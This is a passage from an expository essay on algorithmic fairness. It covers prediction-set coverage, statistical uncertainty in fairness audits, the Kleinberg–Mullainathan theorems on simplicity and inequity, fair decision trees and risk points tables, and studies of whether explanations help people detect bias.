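Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the length of the lists instead. Their evidence is indirect, because none of the four arms used lists designed to have equal lengths in every group. They infer the benefit from a correlation across the experiments, and the biography task is an exception. In that task, the lists with a fixed overall average were almost the same length for women and men, yet the help ratio was 1.34, slightly worse than with equalized coverage.

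In a follow-up, *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants, which made it less expensive to compare five methods on four datasets. They first checked the substitution on the three original tasks. Equalized coverage was less fair than ordinary lists with both language models and human participants, but by different amounts. In the voice task, one sex benefited 28% more than the other with human participants and 79% more with language models. On all four datasets, methods with fairer results tended to have smaller gaps in list length and larger gaps in coverage. These are still correlations, and the researchers call for experiments that isolate the cause.

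If older people's occupations are harder to predict, lists of equal length will miss the right answer more often for older people, so a promise of 90% coverage will be false for them. The designer could tell users the true coverage for each group, but that wouldn't make the lists more accurate. As with calibration and equal error rates, only a better model for the group that is harder to predict removes the conflict between equal lengths and equal coverage.

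### How certain is the audit?

Auditors work from samples too, so any gap they find between groups is itself uncertain. Suppose an audit of a reoffending tool covers 40 minority defendants and 400 majority defendants who did not reoffend. The tool flagged 10 of the 40 (25%) and 60 of the 400 (15%), so the false positive rates differ by ten percentage points. The standard error of this gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) ≈ 0.071,

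and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −4 to 24 points. The data are compatible with no gap, with a slight gap in the minority's favour, and with a very large gap against it.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 minority defendants, so adding thousands of majority defendants would hardly narrow the interval. If the two rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 83 minority defendants for the interval to exclude zero. The formula is also only approximate for small groups. In simulations with another subgroup measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that such simple intervals became more reliable at around 200 people. A formula better suited to small samples gives an interval of about −1 to 26 points, which still includes zero.

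*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a gap unresolved. Concluding that the tool is fair would be a mistake, because a test can easily miss a real gap in a small subgroup. In the paper's simulations, a test detected the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. For example, a lender that refuses half of all applicants will refuse everyone in a group of four about one time in 16 by chance alone.

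Real audits often face this problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risks, estimates that an auditor needs roughly 8,000 patients per group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap. The median subgroup in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

Audit verdicts can even depend on technical details unrelated to fairness. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. A model passed if the gap between groups was within five points. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the five-point limit changed, while none of the other 43 did. Publishing the intervals would therefore have shown readers which verdicts were fragile.

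The calculation for the 40 defendants treats the tool as fixed, but a different training sample would have produced a different tool. Panero and colleagues measure both sources of uncertainty with the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new samples:

1. Draw a new dataset from the original at random, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Split it into a training part and a test part.
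3. Redraw the training part many times, fit a model each time, and measure its fairness and accuracy on the test part.
4. Repeat the whole process many times and look at the spread of the results.

One test of interval estimates used models with a built-in limit on unfairness, which caps how much of the prediction can come from race, sex and age. Some of the models still exceeded the limit on the test data. For 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data, the intervals for models with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped so much that the models couldn't be distinguished. With 20,800 law students, the intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with similar limits. A designer who reports only the best estimate for COMPAS would make the choice between models seem more precise than the data support.

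Panero and colleagues also say that one can argue a model is fair if the intervals for the effects of race, sex and age all include zero. This standard is too lenient for small samples, because a model passes more easily when the auditor has less data. In the example with 40 defendants, the tool passes if the auditor has to prove that there is a gap, but fails if the developer has to prove that the gap is below five points. Putting the burden of proof on the auditor therefore gives the smallest groups the least protection.

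*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data or pooling similar groups. If a group is still too small, the paper recommends a different kind of evidence, including which features the model uses, how they relate to group membership and how the institution makes its decisions. To get that evidence, an auditor has to look inside the model and examine the procedure around it.

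## Must a simpler model be less fair?

A small model is easier for an auditor to follow. Designers therefore often simplify a model by using fewer features or by sorting cases into a handful of categories. They expect to lose some accuracy, and may accept the loss because they hope that people can check a simple model for unfairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simplification can also make the decisions less fair. The redlining bank, for example, scored everyone on neighbourhood alone, so it turned away 40 Black applicants who were good risks.

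In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, an institution has a limited number of places to fill. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. Applicants with the same features have the same quality, whichever group they belong to, but fewer members of D have the features that go with high quality. A simplification merges applicants with different features and gives them all their average quality as a score. The institution then admits people from the highest score down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the outcome by its efficiency (the average quality of those admitted) and its equity (the share of those admitted who come from D).

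### A college that drops the essay

They illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose groups A and D each have 100 applicants, and 60 in A but only 30 in D wrote a strong essay, perhaps because D's schools have less money. Quality here is the probability of graduating, which is 0.8 for anyone with a strong essay and 0.4 for anyone with a weak one. The college has 90 places and breaks ties at random.

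| Score | Average quality of those admitted | Share from D | Calibrated within groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, using the essay | 0.80 | 33% | Yes |
| No essay | 0.58 | 50% | No |
| No essay, but group membership | 0.64 | 0% | Yes |
| 30 strong D applicants separated from the rest | 0.63 | 61% | No |

With the full score, the 90 applicants with strong essays take all the places. Without the essay, the college can't tell anyone apart. Everyone gets a score of

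(90 × 0.8 + 110 × 0.4) / 200 = 0.58,

and the college draws lots, so on average it admits 45 people from each group.

The college might then look at which group each applicant belongs to. The A applicants have an average quality of 0.64 and the D applicants 0.52, so a college that ranks people by these averages fills every place from group A. It had no reason to do this when it read the essays, because a strong essay meant 0.8 in both groups. Without the essay, group membership became a clue to what the essay would have shown. This clue recovers only about a tenth of the resolution that the essay provided, but it can still decide every place because a ranking depends only on the order of the applicants.

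Requiring calibration within groups makes this worse. The score of 0.58 is too low for group A and too high for group D. If the college wants calibration within groups but won't bring back the essay, it has to use 0.64 for group A and 0.52 for group D, and those scores shut out group D. The full score is calibrated within groups without using group membership. So a designer who wants a score to be both simple and calibrated within groups may end up excluding the disadvantaged group.

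The college could still avoid that result by changing how it uses the scores. For example, it could leave its estimates at 0.64 and 0.52 and reserve half the places for each group. The average quality would be 0.58, the same as with the lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan set such adjustments aside to study the scores themselves.

The last row of the table shows the kind of improvement they have in mind. The college first admits the 30 D applicants with strong essays, then fills the other 60 places by lottery from the remaining 170 people. Those 170 have an average quality of about 0.54, and 70 of them are in group D. The average quality of those admitted rises from 0.58 to 0.63, and D's share of the places rises from 50% to 61%.

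### Two theorems

The first theorem generalises that last row. It covers any score whose categories fix some features and leave the others open, such as "good grades, any essay". Dropping a feature or using a short decision tree produces categories of this form. If such a score puts people of different quality in the same category, some more complex score is at least as good on efficiency and equity for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places.

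The proof works by moving applicants out of a category. Any category that contains both groups includes D applicants with the category's best combination of features. Moving a few of them into their own category ranks them higher, which raises both the average quality of the people admitted early and the share of them who are from D.

The harder case is a score that never merges people from different groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some A applicant must have a higher score than a D applicant with identical features. The designer can move the D applicant up if the two applicants' true quality is at or above both scores, or move the A applicant down if it is at or below both. If it lies between them, the designer can move a few people of each kind into a new category in the middle.

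Sometimes the improvement requires moving a random selection of the people who have the same features and group, rather than all of them. Certain scores in a slightly wider class than the simple ones can't be improved without this random selection.

By the second theorem, if a score ignores group membership and merges people of different quality, splitting its categories by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. Within any merged category, the A applicants have the higher average quality because more of them have the stronger features. Splitting the category therefore moves the A applicants up and the D applicants down. Repeating this for every category gives the result.

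A similar effect may occur outside machine learning. Some American localities have banned employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such bans. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race as a clue to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also compare simplification to stereotyping, since both treat distinguishable people as if they were alike.

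Both theorems need a strong form of disadvantage. The ratio of A applicants to D applicants must rise with every step up in quality, which is essentially the pattern that Camp found in the COMPAS scores. In the college example, the ratio is 40 to 70 among weak applicants and 60 to 30 among strong ones. A lower average for group D isn't enough, as another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows:

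| Features | Quality | A applicants | D applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 4 | 6 |
| First only | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| Second only | 0.20 | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 34 | 35 |

Group A has the higher overall average, 0.182 against 0.174. Suppose a designer drops the second feature. Among people with the first feature, D applicants average 0.825 and A applicants 0.72. Among people without it, D applicants are also slightly ahead, at 0.050 against 0.047. Adding group membership to this simple score would help group D and raise efficiency, the opposite of what happened at the college. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once we divide them by a third factor.

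### Would the full score be fairer?

In the college example, the full score gives group D only 33% of the places, while the lottery gives it 50%, so the first theorem is not a reason to go back to the full score. Breaking ties in favour of group D would help if there were few places, since the first 30 would all go to D applicants, but it would make no difference with 90 places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report the same pattern in their own example and accept that it seems to support the idea that simple rules are fairer. They answer that some other complex rule still beats the simple one on both counts.

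But in the college's case, that rule treats equally strong applicants very differently. A D applicant with a strong essay is certain to get in, while an A applicant with an equally strong essay has a 35% chance, the same as someone with a weak essay. This violates individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. The full score satisfies it, at least if essays are the right measure of similarity.

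The ranking of the rules also changes if we measure fairness by error rates. The table shows the share of eventual graduates in each group whom the college would admit:

| Rule | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 45% | 45% |
| Full score | 75% | 46% |
| Strong D applicants first | 35% | 65% |

The lottery meets both equal opportunity and demographic parity exactly, while the rule that is supposed to improve on it has a gap of 30 percentage points. Someone who defines fairness as equal rates would say the college had made its admissions less fair. Under the theorem's definition, the change is an improvement because every additional place for group D is a gain, even when D already has more than half.

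The improvement also depends on using group membership. In this example, no rule that ignores it can beat the lottery on both counts. A third of the strong applicants are in group D, compared with 64% of the weak ones, so admitting more strong applicants without regard to group always lowers D's share. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend using group membership to repair damage that simplification has caused. They point out that "group" might mean a poor region or a badly funded school, which admissions officers already take into account. They add that even where the law forbids using a characteristic, lawmakers need to know what is lost by forbidding it.

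I think the second theorem is more troubling than the first, because it holds even if no one wants a larger share for group D. A college that cares only about graduation rates will have a new reason to discriminate once it simplifies its score. A ban on discrimination will then lower its graduation rate, which it would not have done before the score was simplified.

### Counting errors instead of places

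Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects to measuring fairness by the share admitted, because a perfectly accurate decision-maker should count as perfectly fair. Agarwal's measure adds up four kinds of error. Two hurt the disadvantaged group (D): rejecting a D applicant who would have succeeded and accepting an applicant from the advantaged group (A) who won't. The other two, rejecting an A applicant who would have succeeded and accepting a D applicant who won't, are given the same weight or less. If all four count equally, the fairest rule is the most accurate one. If errors that hurt group A count for nothing, the measure becomes an extreme form of affirmative action.

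With this measure, Agarwal proves that for any score that ignores group membership and merges people of different quality, there is a more complex score that is both fairer and more accurate. The proof again relies on separating a few of the best D applicants from a merged category, but it no longer needs Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumption about how the groups differ. The more complex score also gives group D a larger share of the places. Agarwal extends the result to some scores that do use group membership, though without the earlier assumption, D's share is guaranteed only not to fall.

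The new measure changes the verdict on the full score. These are the expected numbers of errors at the college:

| Error | Lottery | Full score | Strong D applicants first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a D applicant who would graduate | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| Admits an A applicant who will not graduate | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Rejects an A applicant who would graduate | 35 | 16 | 41 |
| Admits a D applicant who will not graduate | 22 | 6 | 21 |

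The full score makes fewer errors of every kind than the lottery, so it is fairer by Agarwal's measure whatever the weights. It is also fairer than the rule that admits strong D applicants first, unless errors that hurt group A count less than about a quarter as much as errors that hurt group D. Going back to the full score would therefore be an improvement here. But group D would lose 15 of its 45 places, and most of the drop in errors would come from admitting better A applicants and fewer weak D applicants. Whether simplicity made the college less fair depends on whether fairness is measured by the number of places or the number of errors.

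### Interpretable without merging people

The theorems are about simplification, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge is only one way to make a model interpretable. A designer could instead keep the full model and explain its outputs afterwards, without merging people into groups. Agarwal notes that the framework doesn't capture linear models either. A linear model that adds up points for grades, essays and references can give every combination of features its own score, and a person can still follow the addition.

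Points tables are a borderline case. A table that uses small whole numbers will often give the same total to people with different true risks. If the table ignores group membership and each total is assigned the average risk of the people who receive it, the table is a simplification in the sense of the second theorem, so a decision-maker would gain by adding group membership. The gain would be smaller for a table with finer points.

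The theorems also compare the simple score with the true probabilities. The college in the example knows that a strong essay means a 0.8 chance of graduating, but a real college has to estimate this from past students. A model with many categories will have few cases in each, so its estimates may reflect chance variation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that designers often simplify models for this reason. The guaranteed improvement could also be too small to notice, since the proofs may rely on moving only a tiny number of people. Only experiments can measure how much a simpler model loses in practice.

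### Small trees with a limit on unfairness

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, measured the cost for decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions about each case. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose the maximum number of questions.
2. Choose a fairness measure, such as equalized odds, and the largest gap between groups to allow.
3. Have an optimisation program search all trees of that size for the one that classifies the most training cases correctly without exceeding the gap.

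The usual way to grow a tree is to pick one question at a time, which is faster but can miss the best combination.

Jo and colleagues compared trees with other models by counting the numbers each model needs to make one prediction. On the COMPAS data, a tree with two levels of questions needs 7 numbers, logistic regression 6, a small neural network 700 and a random forest 59,126. The count is only a rough guide to interpretability. An ordinary decision tree needs 779, more than the neural network, but they still judge it easier to follow.

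They tested the trees on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, 30,162 people in a census dataset on income, and 1,000 people in a German credit dataset. They compared them with two other ways of growing fair trees and with three general methods for making a model fairer, which they applied to six types of model. At the same level of unfairness, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the small trees. In the German data, a random forest was about six points more accurate than a two-level tree.

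The theory would lead us to expect a difference like this. But the small trees could bring the gap between groups close to zero, which the other methods rarely could. On the COMPAS data, only the small trees covered the whole range of gaps from 0 to 0.3. The average of 4.2 points leaves out the lowest gaps because the complex models had no results there to compare. The theorems show that a better complex rule exists, but a training method may not find it.

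The small trees' near-equality probably comes more from the limit in step 2 than from their size. Jo and colleagues also attribute it to the limit, since none of the rival methods lets the designer cap the gap directly. Some of the equality may also have been easy to achieve. Predicting that nobody reoffends would treat all groups alike, though it wouldn't help a judge, and it would be about 55% accurate on the COMPAS data. The trees' accuracy on the same data ranged from 55% to 68%.

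The search is also slow. Jo and colleagues allowed three hours for each tree, and many of the searches for three-level trees ran out of time. For the census data they had to train on only 2,700 people, although the resulting trees did about as well as the other methods on new cases.

### Points tables for predicting reoffending

Jo and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions, which can't be calibrated the way a probability can. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) built models that give a probability of reoffending (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*). They used records of 1,954 defendants from Broward County and a much larger set from Kentucky. They predicted six types of crime over six months and over two years, which makes 12 prediction problems for each place.

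Their interpretable models included a points table that fits on one page and a model that adds up a contribution from each feature, which a reader can view as charts. They compared these with standard black-box methods, which are too complicated for a person to follow, and with two tools that courts already use, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. The latter is a published points table used in several states.

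Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The black-box models were not significantly better than the interpretable ones on any of the 12 problems, and the best interpretable models beat both existing tools. But models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, so Wang and colleagues recommend training a separate model for each location and updating it over time.

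To assess fairness, Wang and colleagues checked whether scores for general reoffending over two years in Kentucky were calibrated within groups and ranked people about equally well in each group. The points table and the additive model roughly met both standards for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The Public Safety Assessment failed on calibration at its higher scores. It is also a simple table, so simplicity can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues fitted their models to Kentucky's own data.

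These results are encouraging, but they don't refute Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The fairness check covered two interpretable models and one existing tool, so it can't show whether a black-box model would have been fairer. Many unfair systems also pass a test of calibration within groups. A simple model can still have the gaps in error rates that ProPublica found. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model that used only age had a gap between Black and white defendants similar to the one in COMPAS.

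The effect on defendants also depends on the judges. According to research by Stevenson that Wang and colleagues discuss, the racial gap in pretrial release seems to have grown when Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. But judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more across the state.

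Simple tables have one advantage that the theorems leave out. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge can take account of facts that aren't in the database because the judge can see how many points each factor adds. A college with a simple score could also read the essays of borderline applicants. This would restore some of the lost information if the people using the score look for the missing facts and don't fall back on group membership.

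Simplicity can also limit the ways to make a model fairer. Wang and colleagues note that fairness methods generally involve transformations that people can't interpret. One method that Jo and colleagues tested removes from each feature the part that correlates with race or sex. "Number of previous arrests" then becomes an adjusted number with no everyday meaning, and a points table based on it would be short but hard to understand. Setting a limit on unfairness during the search for a model, as Jo and colleagues do, leaves the features unchanged.

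### Many models that are almost as good

One reason a one-page table can predict as well as a random forest is that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A large set may well contain a simple model. Jo and colleagues cite work by Semenova and colleagues that uses this idea to judge how likely it is that a simpler model can match a complex one's accuracy. The same reasoning applies to fairness, because models that are equally accurate overall can make mistakes about different people.

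The college example shows how much room this can leave. Suppose that essays hardly matter, so that strong applicants have a 0.60 chance of graduating and weak ones 0.58:

| Score | Average quality of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.600 | 33% |
| No essay | 0.589 | 50% |
| No essay, but group membership | 0.592 | 0% |

All three rules are within about one percentage point of each other on quality, and the simplest has the largest share from group D. The theorems still hold, since admitting the strong D applicants first would do slightly better than the lottery on quality and give D an even larger share. But a college that preferred the lottery would give up very little. The rule that excludes group D entirely does slightly better on quality than the lottery, so a designer who compared the two simple scores on quality alone would exclude the group for a gain of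 only 0.003.

The argument shows only that a model both simple and fair may exist. A dataset might allow one accurate model that is simple and another that is fair, but none that is both. Semenova and colleagues did not consider fairness, and evidence on models that are both simple and fair is still limited. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers varied the number of features a model could use and measured the gaps between groups. The results depended on the dataset, and especially on how strongly the sensitive characteristic was correlated with the outcome and with the other features.

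A designer can test whether a simpler model is less fair for a particular decision by fitting a simple model and a fuller one, then comparing whom each would accept. If the fuller model would accept many strong applicants from the disadvantaged group whom the simple one would reject, the college should probably go back to reading essays.

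## Does interpretability help people find unfairness, and is it needed for that?

Designers who simplify a model hope that people will then be able to check it for unfairness. Nobody can list in advance every way a credit-scoring system might discriminate, so tests cannot cover them all. But a person who can follow the system's reasoning can judge whether it is sound, and may notice a problem nobody had thought to test for.

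This argument is popular. Of 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability, 26 also discuss fairness, according to *Beyond XAI* (2023). Evidence from users is much harder to find. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 128 of the 18,254 explainable AI papers searched, or 0.7%, included any evaluation with people.

### Looking for race or sex among the features

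*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) collects the claims that 175 articles make about explanations and fairness. Some articles treat an explanation as necessary for fairness, and others treat it as a guarantee of fairness. Both claims are too strong. ProPublica measured the error rates of COMPAS without any explanation of its scores. The redlining bank's rule, which uses only an applicant's neighbourhood, is easy to understand but unfair.

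A more careful claim is that explanations help people detect discrimination. Deck and colleagues cite the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim for the idea that an explanation can reveal mechanisms that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Researchers usually look at how much a model relies on characteristics such as race or sex. Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, are especially common. LIME makes small changes to one applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides the difference between a base value and the applicant's score among the features.

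Knowing whether a model uses race or sex isn't enough to tell whether it is fair. Someone who checked only the list of features would clear the redlining bank, because race isn't on it. They would also be suspicious of Wisconsin's separate risk tools for women and men, although a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Deck and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between features, which makes these methods poorly suited to finding a neighbourhood that stands in for race.

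This way of checking also rests on a moral assumption. Following Binns, Deck and colleagues argue that anyone who counts every use of race or sex as unfair assumes that groups differ only because of people's own choices. If past injustice caused the differences, a designer may need to use group membership to correct for it, as the college did when it admitted strong applicants from the disadvantaged group first.

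### Can people correct a biased recommendation?

Even an imperfect explanation might help the person making the final decision. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave a recommendation for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

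The researchers chose biographies on which the system's mistakes followed stereotypes:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Professors whom the system called teachers | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Teachers whom the system called professors | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

They then randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group saw no explanation. For the second, LIME highlighted job-related words that had influenced the recommendation, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the third, it highlighted influential words associated with gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The explanations came from two real models with different vocabularies, but both models made the same 14 recommendations.

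Explanations didn't make people more accurate. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The system was right on 8 of the 14 biographies, so a participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 57%.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study, reports that participants who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system than those who saw job-related words. But they rejected correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones, and the ratio of useful to harmful overrides did not improve.

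This still affected fairness. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of female professors and 22% of male professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations that highlighted gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, because participants labeled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not they were. Explanations that highlighted job-related words widened it. The gendered words made decisions fairer by the standard of equalized odds, although participants were no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. If the system had made the opposite mistakes, the same suspicion might have widened the gap.

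Participants also rated the system's fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.5 when they were gendered, although the recommendations were identical. People who gave the lowest rating overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. The highlighted words therefore affected participants' opinions and decisions, but didn't help them find the mistakes.

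The participants were members of the public judging deliberately difficult cases, and professional recruiters might do better. Still, the result is consistent with other research. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and that in many studies they made people worse at this.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build models that people can understand from the start. That would avoid inaccurate explanations, but inaccuracy wasn't the problem in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, who used logistic regression so that the highlighted words would reflect how the models worked. However, participants saw only the highlighted words and never the full list of weights, so the experiment doesn't show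 whether people who could study a whole simple model would correct it more successfully.

### Understanding a biased model and trusting it less

People may be better at judging a model as a whole than at spotting its individual mistakes. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this with 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers trained a loan model on census data using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test sample, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

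In the first part of the study, 438 participants saw the model's decisions about the same seven cases. Each of six groups saw a different kind of diagram, including charts made by LIME and SHAP. Participants answered factual questions, such as which feature had mattered most, and then said whether they thought the model was biased and whether they trusted it.

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was −0.28, which means that differences in understanding accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. The likely reason is that they noticed the bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying these gives

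0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63,

so an extra point of comprehension lowered trust by about 0.63 points through perceived bias. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, they found no clear link between comprehension and trust.

A correlation can't show that understanding caused the distrust, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments. Here are the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
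|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit figures for each feature's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but complicate the diagram | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results support the case for interpretability. A clearer diagram made people more suspicious of a biased model, and people trusted a fairer model more. But the model's actual fairness had only a small effect on how biased people thought it was. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be only about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the biased model would report more bias than one who saw the fairer model.

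Third, complicating the diagram reduced perceived bias almost as much as making the model fairer did, and people's comprehension scores hardly changed. A lender could therefore win some trust by redesigning its charts without changing its decisions.

People's own interests mattered even more. Participants' trust was about 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one. Deck and colleagues describe similar research, in which people's views of a system's fairness depended mainly on whether they liked the outcome.

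The loan model was also an easy case because it used sex directly and its diagrams showed this. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. People who react to the word "sex" in a diagram might miss redlining in a model that uses only neighbourhoods.

### Explanations that serve some groups better than others

An explanation of a model can itself be unfair, by being less accurate or less useful for some groups.

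Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches the model it describes. For a simple model that imitates a complicated one, it is the share of cases in which the two agree. Suppose a lender uses such an imitation to explain its decisions on 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The imitation agrees with the real model on 864 majority applicants (96%) and 70 minority applicants (70%). Overall agreement is 93%, but for 30 of the 100 minority applicants, the lender would be giving reasons from a rule that would have decided their case differently.

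Ferry and colleagues describe experiments that found such gaps in finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. The size of the gap depended on the model and the explanation method. Methods that make explanations more robust may reduce it, but the researchers who ran one set of experiments also stress that users need to know about any gap that remains.

An accurate explanation can still be harder for some people to act on than for others. Counterfactual explanations often describe recourse, which is what a person can do to change an unfavourable decision. They might tell a refused loan applicant how much more income would have been enough. Suppose a lender requires an income of $40,000, and refused applicants earn $37,000 on average in one group and $30,000 in another. Refused applicants in the first group need $3,000 more on average, and those in the second need $10,000 more.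 A test of equalized odds could miss this difference, because the lender's error rates could be the same for both groups.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and propose a single standard for this field. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in social group. Both get a loan, so the outcomes are equal, but the explanations show that the model penalised one more for debt and rewarded the other more for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias.

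Their standard requires that, for any two groups a and b,

P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = a) = P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = b).

Here E is the explanation, S is any set of possible explanations, X is the features relevant to the task, and A is the group. In words, people with the same relevant features should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, regardless of their group.

It is hard to decide which features are relevant. Suppose a risk tool has to use sex to be calibrated for both women and men. A woman and a man with the same criminal record will then receive different explanations, which breaks the rule. If the designer instead counts sex as relevant, the rule never applies to a woman and a man, because they cannot share all the relevant features. Requiring equal explanations can therefore conflict with calibration within groups, and someone has to decide which matters more.

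Popoola and Sheppard also want all groups to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, but they know of no measure of this. For example, two applicants might receive equally accurate explanations of why they were refused, but only one might have a friend who works in a bank and can say what to do next.

Some researchers are sceptical of using post-hoc explanations as proof of fairness. To know whether a model treats groups alike, an auditor has to know what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Data about actual people can't show this without assumptions about causes. A post-hoc explanation can also make an unfair model look fair.

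### Could people find the same bias from outside?

Given these problems, perhaps people should look for unfairness in some other way. The philosopher Krishnan makes a general case for this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Like Lipton, Krishnan complains that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Krishnan's more important argument is that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and don't need it if they can achieve that another way. Krishnan thinks that demanding interpretability limits the search for solutions, by "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

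Detecting bias is a good test of this argument, and much of the evidence supports it. An auditor can find unequal error rates by comparing predictions with outcomes, as ProPublica did. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) presents FairDream, a tool that does part of this work for people with no training in data science. For each feature, it compares how often the model selects people in different categories and alerts the user to large gaps. In a test on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000, it flagged a gap between people under 29 and people aged 29 to 37.

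FairDream found this gap without any explanation of how the model worked. But the alert doesn't show whether the model is unfair to young people. In the data, 4% of people under 29 earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of the older group, so even a perfect model would have triggered the alert. To judge the model, the user has to compare its errors in the two groups, which again requires only predictions and outcomes.

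Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list interpretable models as one approach, alongside openness about data and procedures, open-source software, and inspection of a model's outputs. Their list is compatible with Krishnan's view. The question is whether the other approaches can do everything people want from interpretability.

Comparing a model's predictions with past records can easily miss a problem that the records hide. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a model that predicted a low risk for patients with asthma would have passed a comparison with the hospital's records, because extra treatment had kept these patients' death rate low. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk could have recognised the danger at once.

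Interpretability can also help find unfairness toward small groups. An auditor with records for only 30 uninsured Black patients can't reliably measure a model's error rate for them, but may still be able to see that the model relies on a feature that would put them at a disadvantage.

A third is a group that nobody has thought to check. In the chest X-ray example, the model did badly on untreated patients, who had no chest tube. A hospital could discover this by comparing patients with and without tubes, but only if it suspected that tubes mattered. An image that highlighted the tube as the most important region might raise that suspicion.

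Krishnan could reply that the comparison of patients, rather than the picture, would establish the bias. That seems right. Interpretability can help people decide where to look, and they can then use outcome data to check whether there is a problem and how large it is. Interpretability isn't strictly necessary for the first step, because doctors, patients and automated searches for badly predicted groups can also provide leads.

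### Are people owed an explanation?

Outcome statistics are of little use to an applicant whom a bank has refused. Suppose she suspects that the bank counted a debt she has repaid. Even if she learns that the bank's error rates are equal for women and men, she can't tell whether it made a mistake about her.

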